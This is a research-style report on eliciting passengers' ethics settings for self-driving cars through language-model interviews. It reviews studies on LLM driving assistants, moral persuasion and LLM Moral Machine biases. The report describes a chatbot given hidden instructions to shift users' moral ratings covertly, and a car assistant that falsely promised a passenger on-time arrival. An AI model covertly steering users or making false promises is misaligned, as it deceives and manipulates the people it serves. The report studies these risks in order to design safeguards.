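However, the fixed penalty only discourages risky trajectories, and it did not prevent a crash in one simulated merge, where the car hit a vehicle that would not give way. The weights in that run came from a written description of the traffic, not from a passenger, and the description wrongly stated that there was no immediate risk of collision. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues blame the crash on the low priority that this gave to risk. Such a penalty has no influence if every trajectory the planner considers is above 5%, since they all receive the same penalty, or if the planner underestimates the probability.

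The 5% threshold is also far too high for a personal ethics setting. The cyclist question in the previous section involved a few serious injuries in 10 million passes, and nearly all ordinary choices between a passenger's safety and a cyclist's carry risks well below 5%.

The planner's collision term also does not distinguish between victims. Suppose a manoeuvre carries a 2% chance of hitting a lorry, which would mainly hurt the passenger, and a 3% chance of hitting a cyclist. The planner combines these into a 4.9% chance of a collision (1 − 0.98 × 0.97). To use a passenger weight, it would have to calculate harm to the passenger and harm to third parties separately.

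The requests had modest effects on the simulated driving. The car averaged 3.1 metres per second during a merge after "Be conservative" and 3.5 after the requests to hurry. Every merge took between 10.0 and 10.4 seconds because the pace depended on the surrounding traffic. No passengers took part, so it is unknown whether people would feel the car did what they had approved.

### Three commands, or a guess from context

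Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, give the language model much less freedom. Their software transcribes a spoken request, reduces it to one of three commands (fast, comfort or stop), and prompts the passenger to confirm it. One neural network drives in the fast style and another in the comfort style, and both respond to the stop command.

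In a test with 33 requests, the model chose the right command for 32. Its one error was serious because it mistook a request to stop for a request for comfort. The passenger could correct this when asked to confirm the command, but somebody who urgently needs to stop doesn't want to answer questions. In simulation, the average gap to the vehicle ahead was 3.0 seconds with the fast style and 6.4 seconds with the comfort style, and neither caused a collision in 25 runs.

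Engineers can test a few commands thoroughly, which is another reason to prefer the three positions suggested earlier to letting passengers adjust six weights freely. But three commands cannot include conditions, so the software would have to store a separate choice for each type of trip.

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* and infer what passengers want from more than their words. They collected descriptions of trips from 226 adults, including what each person said, their mood, physical condition, posture and trust in the car, and the situation they were in. They then trained a language model on these records to infer the destination and whether the driving style should be aggressive, standard or conservative.

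The model's accuracy, averaged over those two tasks, was 51% with people's words alone and 83% with all the information. Most of the improvement came from the description of the situation, which raised accuracy from 59% to 83% when the researchers added it last. The model received all the cues as written descriptions, so the result doesn't show that cameras in a car could detect them. Luo and colleagues did not test the system with passengers.

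Inference may work well for comfort, since a passenger with motion sickness shouldn't have to explain how to brake, but it is a poor way to choose an ethics setting. Somebody rushing to hospital may want to go faster without thinking that cyclists matter less. The records also include age, sex and occupation, so the software could treat two passengers differently before either had mentioned other people's safety. The main account of the system doesn't include a step where the passenger approves the inference.

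### What the passenger should confirm

A confirmation step catches misunderstandings and creates the record of the passenger's choice that courts and insurers would need. Braoui and colleagues' question is quick to answer, but "drive more carefully" could mean many things. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues give a fuller description, which helps only if it matches the numbers. The same language model writes the description and the numbers, and the researchers acknowledge doubts about how faithful such explanations are.

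For an ethics setting, it would be safer for ordinary software to produce the summary from the stored numbers, using sentences that engineers wrote and tested beforehand. The language model can still run the rest of the conversation. The summary should state:

- what changes for people outside the car as well as for the passenger
- when the setting applies, for instance only on trips without children
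- any part of the request that the car will not follow

If the passenger doesn't answer, the old setting should stay in place. For a new customer, that would be the impartial 0.5.

### Passengers who argue with the car

Some passengers will ask for more protection than the law allows, and the car will have to refuse. Stampf, Colley and colleagues (2024) studied refusals in virtual reality in *Exploring Passenger-Automated Vehicle Negotiation Utilizing Large Language Models for Natural Interaction*. Their 14 participants rode in a car that would not exceed the speed limit, on their way to collect a cake from a bakery that would close two minutes before they arrived.

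Each participant made the trip six times. On one trip, the car silently ignored requests. On the other five, a voice assistant was stubborn, changed the subject, asked about the hurry and explained the risks, argued for the benefits of driving slowly, or appealed to the feelings of friends and family. For eight participants the assistant adapted its replies, and for six it repeated its first reply.

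Participants found the adaptive assistant more satisfying than the repetitive one, but still rated it slightly below neutral (−0.36 versus −1.28 on a scale from −2 to 2). Average frustration was 16.4 out of 21 when the car ignored them and 10.0 when the assistant asked questions and explained. One participant called the emotional appeals intimidating and judgmental. Even with the explanations, 10 of the 14 wanted to take over the driving. The two groups were small and unequal in size, so the exact scores mean little, but it is plausible that people take a refusal better when they know the reason.

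Several participants tried to outwit the assistant. One claimed to have an emergency, another insisted that the road sign showed a higher limit, and five bargained for a few extra kilometres per hour. After one long discussion, the assistant falsely promised that the car would arrive on time. The car never exceeded the speed limit because the assistant did not control its speed. An ethics conversation needs the same separation. The language model can explain the upper limit, but other software should enforce it.

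### What assistants in current cars can change

Waymo and Tesla both have conversational assistants in their cars, but neither offers anything like an ethics setting. Riders in Waymo's new Ojai robotaxis can ask Google's Gemini to adjust the air conditioning or recommend a coffee shop. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), they can also ask it to pull over. Gemini cannot otherwise control the car's movement or route, and it has no access to real-time driving data. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) also describes the assistant as entirely independent of the driving system.

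Tesla's assistant, Grok, has more influence over the trip. Tesla North's *Tesla's New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice* (2025) reported that drivers could tell it where to go and add or remove stops. If the supervised self-driving system is on, the car follows the new route. Tesla's undated support page, which states that Grok issues no commands to the vehicle, is out of date. Basenor's *Tesla 2026.26 Summer Update*, a vendor's blog post about a July 2026 release, lists climate control, music, phone calls and the glovebox among Grok's new functions, but these don't affect how the car drives.

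Because the assistant is separate from the driving system, a misheard sentence can't change how the car drives. A company could add an ethics conversation and keep most of this protection by holding the conversation before the trip and sending the driving system only one of a few tested settings.

### An invented conversation

In the following invented conversation, a new customer is setting up a robotaxi account on a phone, in a country where the EU rules apply. The car offers weights of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2, and its planner counts the people on each side.

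1. The passenger begins: *I want the car to protect my family first.* This could refer to relatives in the car or on the pavement, to emergencies or to every trip. The software shouldn't turn it into a number yet.
2. The software replies: *The rules here don't let the car put people inside it ahead of people outside. It can treat everyone equally, or give people outside extra protection. Are you thinking of trips when your family is in the car with you?* It states the limit and the reason at the start, so that the passenger doesn't spend ten minutes bargaining for something unavailable.
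3. The passenger answers: *Yes, my two kids are in the back most mornings. When it's only me I'm less worried.* This is a condition that a slider would have missed. The software now needs one setting for trips with children and another for trips alone.
4. The software asks: *Let's start with trips alone. Your car is passing a cyclist, with a stone wall on the other side. If it leaves the cyclist more room, then in every 10 million passes 5 fewer cyclists but 7 more passengers will be seriously hurt. Should it leave more room?* This is the first of the seven questions, and a "yes" suggests 0.35 or 0.2.
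5. The passenger says: *Yes. I've got a car around me and they haven't.* The reason reveals a possible mistake, because the injury figures already take the cyclist's lack of protection into account. The passenger may be counting it twice.
6. The software checks: *The figures already allow for that. Would you still say yes? And what if it were 3 fewer cyclists and 8 more passengers?* It corrects the misunderstanding without suggesting which answer is better.
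7. The passenger decides: *Still yes to the first, because I'm the one who brought a car onto the road. No to the second. With the kids in the car, no to both. And I'm not promising to die for a stranger.* The answers for trips alone put the weight between the two questions' switching points, 0.27 and 0.42, which fits 0.35. With the children, the answer fits 0.5. The last remark calls for a ceiling.
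8. The software asks: *When you're alone, what is the highest chance of your own death that the car may accept as part of this extra protection for others: none, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100, 1 in 10, or no limit?* The ceiling must apply only to the extra protection. If the car refused every risk above it, a pedestrian could face certain death because the passenger would not accept a 2% chance, and that would put the passenger first. Above the ceiling, the car should therefore go back to treating everyone equally.
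9. The passenger replies: *One in a hundred.* The software stores this separately from the weight.
10. The software summarises: *When you travel alone, the car will accept up to 18 more serious injuries to passengers to prevent 10 to people outside. If your own risk of death would be above 1 in 100, it will treat everyone equally. When you book a trip with a child, each person in the car will count the same as each person outside. The car will not put your family first, as you originally asked. Press Confirm to save this, or tell me what is wrong.* The passenger presses the button, which leaves a clearer record than a spoken "yes".

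The family still gets some of what the passenger wanted, because this planner counts people, so three people in the car outweigh one pedestrian when each faces the same risk. The summary would have to be different for a planner that doesn't count people.

### When to hold the conversation

For a robotaxi, the best time to have this conversation is when the customer sets up an account. The dilemma conversations that Blair and colleagues tested took 18 minutes on average, and the longest took almost 35. At home, people can take that long, stop halfway, or answer a repeated question on another day.

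Buying a private car also leaves enough time for the conversation, but a salesperson has a reason to make the car sound as protective as possible. Other people may use the car too, so each regular adult user should have their own profile, and the car should return to the default when it gets a new owner.

The start of a ride is a bad time for the full conversation. The conversation could last longer than the trip, other passengers may be listening, and people in a hurry may care mostly about arriving on time, as they did in the bakery experiment. The car only needs to show the saved setting then and let an adult choose between the versions for travelling alone and with children.

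There is no time for a conversation in an emergency. Stampf and colleagues' assistant took about three seconds to reply, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres in that time. The passenger would then need time to think, answer and confirm. Passengers therefore have to choose in advance, although this may weaken a later defence of necessity.

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' system also accepts new requests while the car is moving, which makes sense for a passenger who feels dizzy. But a change to an ethics setting should wait until the next trip, so that a passenger stuck behind a slow cyclist can't reduce the cyclist's protection out of impatience.

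## How the conversation can change or misread the answer

A conversation can go wrong by influencing a passenger's answer or by misreading it. Suppose a passenger wants the car to leave cyclists more room, even at some extra risk to the people inside. The interviewer might persuade them to want equal treatment instead, or the software might store 0.5 even though they still want the extra room. The confirmation step can catch a misreading, but it does little against influence, because a passenger who has changed their mind will sincerely approve the new setting.

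Some changes of mind are improvements, such as when a passenger reconsiders after someone explains injury figures they had misunderstood. But a change is suspect when a different interviewer, using equally accurate facts, would have shifted the same passenger's view in the opposite direction.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate persuasion on 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the act with hidden instructions to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. For the other four, it chatted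 about unrelated topics, such as whether cats or dogs are better. The table gives average ratings for the people who returned after two weeks.

| Conversation | Before | Right after | 14 to 16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

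Psychologists often express such changes as Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference by the spread of the scores, and call 0.8 large. Right after the conversation, *d* was about 0.7 for leniency and 1.6 for strictness. Two weeks later, it was about 1.0 for leniency and above 2 for strictness (the paper gives both 2.07 and 2.27). Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the chatty one about equally likeable and convincing. The researchers infer from this that people didn't notice the persuasion, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

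The immediate effect is better established than the lasting one. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people rate the same thing again. In the unrelated chats, ratings that started above 5 did not change at first but had also fallen two weeks later, so ordinary drift may explain part of the lasting shift towards leniency. The unrelated chats also did not cover the act, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the hidden instructions from the effect of discussing the act for five minutes.

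The chatbot's instructions are a warning for anyone who has to approve a car company's interviewer. They described the chatbot as a coach with a "neutral position", but told it to steer people through questions and comparisons without revealing its aim. To make people stricter, it was to raise considerations such as irreversible harm, and to make them more lenient, considerations such as the pressure on the person who did wrong. A car company's interviewer could steer passengers the same way by asking either "Have you thought about who depends on you?" or "Have you thought about how little protects a cyclist?" Both questions sound considerate, and a reviewer who saw only one conversation would have trouble spotting the bias.

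A biased interviewer wouldn't need to say anything false. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate budget facts, but one also appealed to values that favour lower spending and another to values that favour higher spending. Compared with the neutral chatbot, these two moved people's average preference in the direction they argued for. But a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot arguing for lower spending became more committed to their original view, as did more than half of the liberals who talked to the one arguing for higher spending. A car company therefore couldn't correct for a biased interviewer by subtracting the average shift from everyone's answer. The exact figures are uncertain because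 another 178 recruits dropped out or didn't complete the required steps.

Asking passengers whether the chat swayed them is not a good check either. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed people a statement by ChatGPT arguing for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then asked for their own view. The 767 American participants were more likely to agree with whichever statement they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it, yet 80% said it had not influenced them (Scimex, *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*). When asked what they would have answered without the statement, participants still leaned towards the view they had read.

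*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did, but decisions based on negative emotions were harder to shift. A passenger's answer might also be harder to shift if it comes from fear of dying, though this is a guess.

### Models with instructions to stay neutral

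A responsible company would tell its interviewer not to take sides. Rahman, Sadek and Desai tested whether that instruction is enough in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026). In each of three rounds, 200 American adults read a real dilemma from somebody seeking advice, wrote what they would recommend, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. In one, the person seeking advice had to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy.

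The procedure differed only in the second round, when 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models' instructions, which named no values, were to help people reason without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed text of about 350 words, which the researchers had compiled from the same models' output.

The questionnaire used a six-point scale and compared personal values, such as success and independence, with social ones, such as caring for others and respecting tradition. After the conversation, people's priorities had moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers' had (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). All three models had a similar effect. By the end of the third round, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the difference was no longer detectable.

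The study shows that instructions to be neutral don't guarantee that a conversation will have a neutral effect, but it doesn't support the conclusion that chatting makes people want a more protective car. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for values such as achievement and status, while ratings of concern for others barely fell. The questionnaire follows Schwartz's theory of values, in which wanting to be safe oneself belongs to a group that the researchers counted as social. The conversations also took almost four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain some of the effect.

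Participants' written advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. So if the interviewing software mentions that cyclists have no bodywork around them, and the passenger then gives this as their reason, the software may be recording its own suggestion. The dialogue that Blair and colleagues designed reduces this risk at the start, because participants explain their choices before the model suggests anything. The risk returns in the next step, when the model proposes other details to consider.

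### How a small shift could change the setting

None of these experiments involved car passengers or asked people to trade their own physical safety against a stranger's. We therefore don't know how far an interviewer could move such an answer, but simple arithmetic can roughly illustrate the effect of a shift.

Suppose passengers' preferred weights are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.5, and a conversation raises each of them by 0.05. The two cyclist questions suggested earlier have switching points of about 0.27 and 0.42. Two thirds of passengers would still answer both questions as before and get the same setting. The other third would cross a switching point and get the next setting up. For example, a passenger whose preferred weight rose from 0.40 to 0.45 would get a setting of 0.5 instead of 0.35. To spare someone else one unit of risk, this passenger would have accepted 1.5 units before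 the conversation and about 1.2 after it, but the risk accepted under the car's setting would fall from about 1.9 units to 1.

A brief shift in a passenger's priorities can also have a long effect, because the car keeps the setting. People in the neutral-model experiment returned close to their original priorities within minutes, but a passenger who pressed Confirm during the shift might keep the changed setting for a year. People also change their answers without an interviewer, but those changes raise some settings and lower others. An interviewer that nudges everyone the same way would shift risk across the whole fleet.

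### How language models answer driving dilemmas

An interviewer's own leanings matter if it may nudge people. Researchers have tested language models for such leanings by giving them the Moral Machine's crash scenarios. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models, most of them on 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios each. Companies have since replaced these models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows how strongly some of them favored pedestrians over passengers. A value of 0.7 means that the model spared pedestrians about 85% of the time, and −0.7 means about 15%.

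| Who answered | Preference for pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Visitors to the Moral Machine website | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, early versions | −0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, after an update | 0.7 |

The Gemini result is the most worrying for a car company, because a routine update apparently reversed the model's preference without changing the product's name. A company that uses an AI developer's model to interview passengers would have to repeat its tests after every update.

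Newer work suggests that larger models answer more like people. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) compared 75 model configurations by their overall distance from the human average across the Moral Machine's nine factors. This distance fell by about 21% with each tenfold increase in model size, so halving it would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to the human average, especially among small models.

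A model whose answers are close to people's overall may still not interview passengers fairly. In the 52-model study, GPT-4's answers were among the closest to human ones, but its preference for pedestrians was about five times as strong as people's. Software meant to find out what one passenger wants also shouldn't aim to match the average human answer.

### Do the models have stable preferences at all?

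Some of these apparent preferences may come from the test's format. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave models the same crash scenarios with trivial changes in presentation. When they renamed "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", the largest model they tested this way, Llama 3.1 70B, changed 20% of its answers. Listing the two outcomes in the opposite order changed 19%, and swapping only the labels changed 37%. The smaller Llama 2 7B changed more than half of its answers in each test.

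Oh and Demberg also found a flaw in how Takemoto's original experiment generated its crashes. Whenever the choice was between passengers and pedestrians, sparing one group was always labeled "Case 1" and sparing the other "Case 2". A model that favored one label would therefore appear to have a strong preference between passengers and pedestrians. One version of a model called OLMo picked "Case 2" 99% of the time, and even GPT-4 picked it almost twice as often as "Case 1". When Oh and Demberg balanced the labels, some models showed no clear preference on several of the factors.

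Both the 52-model study and the 2026 study report generating crashes by the earlier method. If they didn't correct the labels, their figures for passengers and pedestrians are the least reliable part of their results. In that case, Gemini's reversal could mean that the update changed which label the model tends to choose, not how much weight it gives pedestrians. Either explanation would concern a company that relied on the model to interpret what passengers say.

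Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025), in *Where is morality on wheels?*, built 13,122 choices between pedestrians and passengers and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 models and Mistral-Large had significantly different preferences. GPT-4's choices depended partly on age and gender, which European law forbids a self-driving car to consider. An interviewer with the same tendency might bring up age and gender where they don't belong.

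Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, examined how certain 32 openly available models were about their answers. Certainty varied more between models than between moral factors. Most of Google's Gemma models were confident whatever the dilemma was about, and Meta's Llama models mostly were not. This is a problem for methods like that of Blair and colleagues, in which the software stops asking questions once the model is confident enough in its predictions. If a model tends to be confident regardless of the dilemma, the questions might end before the passenger has said enough.

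An AI interviewer doesn't have to answer the dilemmas itself, but its leanings could still influence the passenger through which considerations it mentions or how it interprets a vague request. The direction of that influence is hard to predict. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured pedestrians in the 2024 tests, but conversations with later models from the same companies moved people towards personal values. The versions and tasks differed, but a company would learn more by measuring how passengers' answers change than by asking the model for its opinion.

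### Three requests with more than one meaning

A passenger's answer can be misread even if the interviewer doesn't influence it. Many requests that passengers would naturally make fit several of the car's settings, and a language model can write a pleasant summary that fits all of them.

"Keep us safe" could mean that the people in the car should come before others, which justifies a passenger weight of 0.7 where the law allows it. It could also mean that the car should drive cautiously, which justifies a weight of 0.5 with a heavier penalty on everyone's risk. In the reversed cyclist question suggested earlier, moving away from the wall leaves 5 fewer passengers but 7 more cyclists seriously hurt. At 0.7, the car moves over because the benefit to passengers (0.7 × 5 = 3.5) outweighs the harm to cyclists (0.3 × 7 = 2.1). A car set to drive cautiously keeps its distance from the cyclists and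 may slow down. If the answer is misread, a nervous passenger who only wanted a gentle ride could end up in a car that moves closer to cyclists.

A passenger who answers "Do whatever is right" hasn't said what they think is right. They might mean that everyone counts equally and the larger group should be protected, which means a weight of 0.5 and a planner that counts people. Or they might agree with Lin's suggestion that whoever brings a car onto the road should bear most of the danger, which could mean a weight of 0.2 however many passengers there are. With four friends in the car, one pedestrian ahead and the same risk for each person, the first setting protects the friends and the second protects the pedestrian.

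The passenger may also have no view and ask the interviewing model to decide. The model's own leanings then matter most, because it has to supply the answer. The software should treat this request as no choice and keep the default unless the passenger answers a concrete question.

The meaning of "My children come first" depends on where the children are. If they ride in the car, the request justifies 0.5 on those trips, which is probably the most protection EU rules allow them in an emergency. If they walk to school along a busy road, the parent may want cars to take more care of people outside, which justifies 0.2 on every trip. Both readings are realistic, since the people whom Takaguchi and colleagues surveyed moved towards whichever program would protect a young relative, in the car or on foot. Choosing 0.2 for a parent who meant to protect children in the car would put those children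 in more danger.

The table gives an invented summary that a passenger could approve under either setting, followed by what each setting would actually do.

| Request | Summary that fits both settings | What the first setting does | What the second setting does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep us safe" | "Safety will come first on every trip." | Accepts up to 23 serious injuries to people outside to prevent 10 to passengers | Treats everyone equally and drives more cautiously, so trips may take longer |
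| "Do whatever is right" | "The car will make the most ethical choice it can." | Treats everyone equally, so four people outweigh one | Accepts up to four times as much risk to each passenger as it spares a person outside, however many are in the car |
| "My children come first" | "Your children's safety will guide how the car drives." | On trips with children, counts each person inside the same as each person outside | On every trip, accepts up to 40 serious injuries to passengers to prevent 10 to people outside |

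The summaries in the second column are smooth and warm, but none of them mentions anyone who loses out. A passenger would have no reason to object, so pressing Confirm wouldn't show that the setting was right. Designers can test a summary by writing it for one setting and checking whether it would also be true of another. If it would, it can't help a passenger notice that the car has confused the two.

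Passengers' satisfaction cannot replace this test. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people rated all three models favourably, but their ratings did not predict whose values would shift. None of the experiments described here tested how often people approve a wrong ethics setting, but the driving assistant of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues shows how this could happen, because it described a gentler ride without mentioning that the weight on collision risk had fallen.

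### Remedies and the evidence for them

Telling passengers that they are talking to software is not enough to keep it from influencing their answers. Krügel and colleagues found that statements written by ChatGPT influenced people who knew it had written them. Changing how the software asks its questions and when it accepts the answers is more promising.

Engineers could write the questions in advance and let the language model only explain them. Every passenger would then get the same wording, which the company could test beforehand and a regulator could read. There is some evidence that fixed wording may also influence passengers less. In the neutral-model experiment, fixed text moved readers' values less than conversation moved other people's. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a biased writing assistant changed attitudes more when people interacted with it than when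 they saw the same suggestions as static text. But fixed text can still sway people, as the ChatGPT statements about sacrificing one person did. The software should also ask for the passenger's reason before the model offers any considerations.

Balancing the order of the options protects against a preference for whichever comes first or last. Oh and Demberg found that balancing removed some apparent preferences in language models, and they note that experiments with people need the same precaution. Randomizing the order for each passenger would keep the fleet's average fair, but it wouldn't help a passenger who always picks the first option. That passenger needs to see the same question in both orders.

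Asking again in a later session can reveal whether a conversation's influence fades. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring people's values before the conversation, independently of it, or after a delay. A car company could ask the first cyclist question before the chat, again at the end, and once more a few days later without the language model. If a passenger answers "yes", then "no", then "yes" again, the "no" probably reflects the conversation, so the company shouldn't use it alone.

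If the passenger still answers "no" after the delay, they may have thought it over and changed their mind for good, or the interviewer may have persuaded them. The interviewer's influence could last through the delay, since the Hong Kong participants still gave shifted ratings after two weeks. The software should show the passenger both answers and ask which one to keep.

Showing consequences in numbers is the most direct remedy for misreading. "Up to 23 serious injuries to people outside to prevent 10 to passengers" fits only one exchange rate, while "Safety will come first" fits many settings. The case for numbers rests on this arithmetic, because none of the experiments above tested whether they help people notice a wrong setting. Numbers offer less protection against influence, since the chatbots that discussed defence spending all gave accurate figures and their framing still influenced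 people. The summary should therefore always include both the injuries prevented and the injuries caused.

To find out whether the interviewer makes a difference, the company could randomly assign new customers to a form or a conversation with the same questions, then compare the resulting settings. If 60% of people got a setting of 0.5 with the form and 65% did with the conversation, the company would need about 1,500 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The nearest existing test is Rahman and colleagues' comparison of conversation with fixed text, which measured general values rather than settings for a car.

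A difference between the groups wouldn't show which answers were better, because the conversation might have cleared up misunderstandings that the form left in place. The company could check this by asking both groups afterwards what their setting would do in a new situation. If people in the conversation group understood their settings better, that would be a reason to keep the conversation. If they understood them no better but chose more protection for themselves, the form would be the safer choice. Trying a second language model would be less informative, since the three models in the neutral experiment all moved people in the same direction.

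## Estimating and checking the passenger's setting

A form or an interview gives the software a short list of the passenger's choices, such as "yes" to one swerve and "no" to another. The software then has to estimate a passenger weight from those choices and judge how reliable the estimate is. The car should keep the default setting unless the answers clearly support another.

### From answers to a range

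Suppose swerving puts the passenger at risk *p*, and going straight puts a third party at risk *q*. By the knob's formula, a passenger with weight *x* wants the car to swerve when *xp* is less than (1 − *x*)*q*, which is the same as

*x*/(1 − *x*) < *q*/*p*

The left side is the passenger's exchange rate, which is how much risk to someone else they would accept to avoid one unit of risk to themselves. The right side is the ratio of the two risks in the question. Each answer therefore puts an upper or lower limit on the exchange rate.

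Take a passenger in a country that allows weights above 0.5, and two questions in which a pedestrian has an 80 in 100 chance of dying if the car goes straight:

- The passenger accepts a swerve that gives them a 20 in 100 chance of dying. The ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so their exchange rate is below 4.
- The passenger refuses a swerve that gives them a 40 in 100 chance. The ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so their exchange rate is above 2.

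Exchange rates of 2 and 4 correspond to weights of 2/3 and 4/5, so *x* lies between about 0.67 and 0.80.

The next question should split this range near the middle. If the passenger's own risk is 30 in 100, the switching point is about 0.73. A "yes" then leaves a range of 0.67 to 0.73, and a "no" leaves 0.73 to 0.80. Each well-placed question roughly halves the range, so four can narrow the full scale from 0 to 1 to a range about 0.06 wide.

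The software often doesn't need to go that far. Under the EU rules, it can stop after the refusal at 40 in 100, which puts the passenger's weight above the probable maximum of 0.5, so further answers about swerving couldn't change what the car may do. If the car offers only a few positions, the software can stop once every value in the range is closest to the same position.

### Allowing for mistakes

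This method fails as soon as the passenger gives one contradictory answer. Suppose they refuse the swerve when their own risk is 40 in 100, then accept it when a third question raises that risk to 50 in 100. The refusal puts the exchange rate above 2, but accepting at the new ratio puts it below 1.6. No weight fits both answers, and the software can't identify which one was a mistake.

A logistic choice model deals with this by treating each answer as likely or unlikely instead of possible or impossible. If *r* is the passenger's exchange rate and *R* is the ratio of risks in the question, then

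probability of accepting the swerve = 1 / (1 + (*r*/*R*)ᵏ)

The number *k* measures how consistent the passenger is. When *R* equals *r*, the passenger considers the two options equally bad and the probability is 50%. The examples below mostly use *k* = 2. With that value, a passenger accepts 80% of the time when going straight seems twice as bad as swerving, and 94% of the time when it seems four times as bad. Statisticians call this kind of model for choices between two options a Bradley–Terry model.

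The model assumes that people make most of their mistakes on close calls, and there is some evidence for this. In the second experiment in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants who were asked who should get a kidney gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on easy questions, but only 86% to 88% of the time on controversial ones.

To estimate the weight, the software starts with several candidate weights and gives each the same probability. After each answer, it multiplies every candidate's probability by the chance that a person with that weight would give that answer, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The table shows this for the passenger above, with percentages rounded.

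| Passenger weight | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answers | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After "yes" at 20 in 100 and "no" at 40 in 100 | 13% | 21% | 29% | 27% | 11% |
| After the contradictory "yes" at 50 in 100 | 27% | 34% | 27% | 11% | 1% |
| After a second "no" at 40 in 100 | 13% | 28% | 37% | 20% | 2% |

The contradictory answer moves the most probable weight from 0.7 to 0.6 and lowers the average from 0.70 to 0.63. Asking the refused question again helps resolve the contradiction. A second "no" makes 0.7 the most probable weight again, whereas a "yes" would have made 0.5 and 0.6 about equally likely.

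The software also has to assume a value for *k*, because a handful of answers isn't enough to measure reliably how consistent somebody is. If the assumed value is too high, the software will overstate the certainty of its estimate. The most direct way to check the value is to repeat questions.

### How many answers a setting needs

The same calculation gives a less reassuring result for the three positions suggested for the EU (0.5, 0.35 and 0.2). When travelling alone, the parent in the invented conversation would accept 7 more injured passengers to spare 5 cyclists, but not 8 more to spare 3, which pointed to 0.35.

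If *k* = 2 and all positions start out equally likely, however, the two answers make 0.35 only 43% likely, compared with 30% for 0.5 and 27% for 0.2. The software would choose 0.35 but would be more likely to be wrong than right. To reach 90%, the passenger would have to give the same pair of answers eight times, or 16 answers in all. A more consistent passenger, with *k* = 4, would still need to give six answers.

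The two outer positions are much easier to tell apart. If the car offered only 0.5 and 0.2, the software could ask the passenger whether the car should accept 10 more injured passengers to spare 5 cyclists. One "yes" raises the probability that the passenger's setting is 0.2 to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%.

A middle position is therefore hard to infer from a passenger's answers. A manufacturer could drop middle positions, or it could use the answers only to suggest a setting and let the passenger decide after reading how many injuries that setting would cause and prevent. The second option seems better because a passenger who understands the summary can choose 0.35 deliberately, and the software doesn't have to infer it from noisy answers to other questions.

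### Letting the software choose the next question

Active learning means choosing each question based on the earlier answers. In one version, the next question is about the case closest to the point where the answer predicted by the current estimate switches from "yes" to "no". In a Bayesian version, it is the question for which the remaining candidate settings predict the most divided answers.

Suppose the software is deciding between weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and asks the passenger whether the car should accept 10 more injured passengers to spare one cyclist. With *k* = 2, somebody with a weight of 0.2 would say "yes" 14% of the time, and somebody with a weight of 0.5 would say it 1% of the time. Nearly everyone would say "no", so that answer only lowers the probability that the passenger's weight is 0.2 from 50% to 47%. The earlier question, about 10 passengers and 5 cyclists, is far more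 useful because the two groups would usually answer it differently.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested how well this works when people are less tidy than the method assumes. They simulated people who compared pairs of cases by weighing 3 to 15 features, and let the software ask up to 50 questions, chosen either actively or at random. The results depended on what went wrong:

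- **Mistakes on close calls.** The Bayesian method still beat random questions, in one test after only 20 of them.
- **Weights that vary from one question to the next.** Active learning had almost no advantage.
- **A lasting change of mind.** With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse.
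- **A wrong model of the person.** When simulated people followed if-then rules or used information that the software lacked, the advantage shrank or disappeared.

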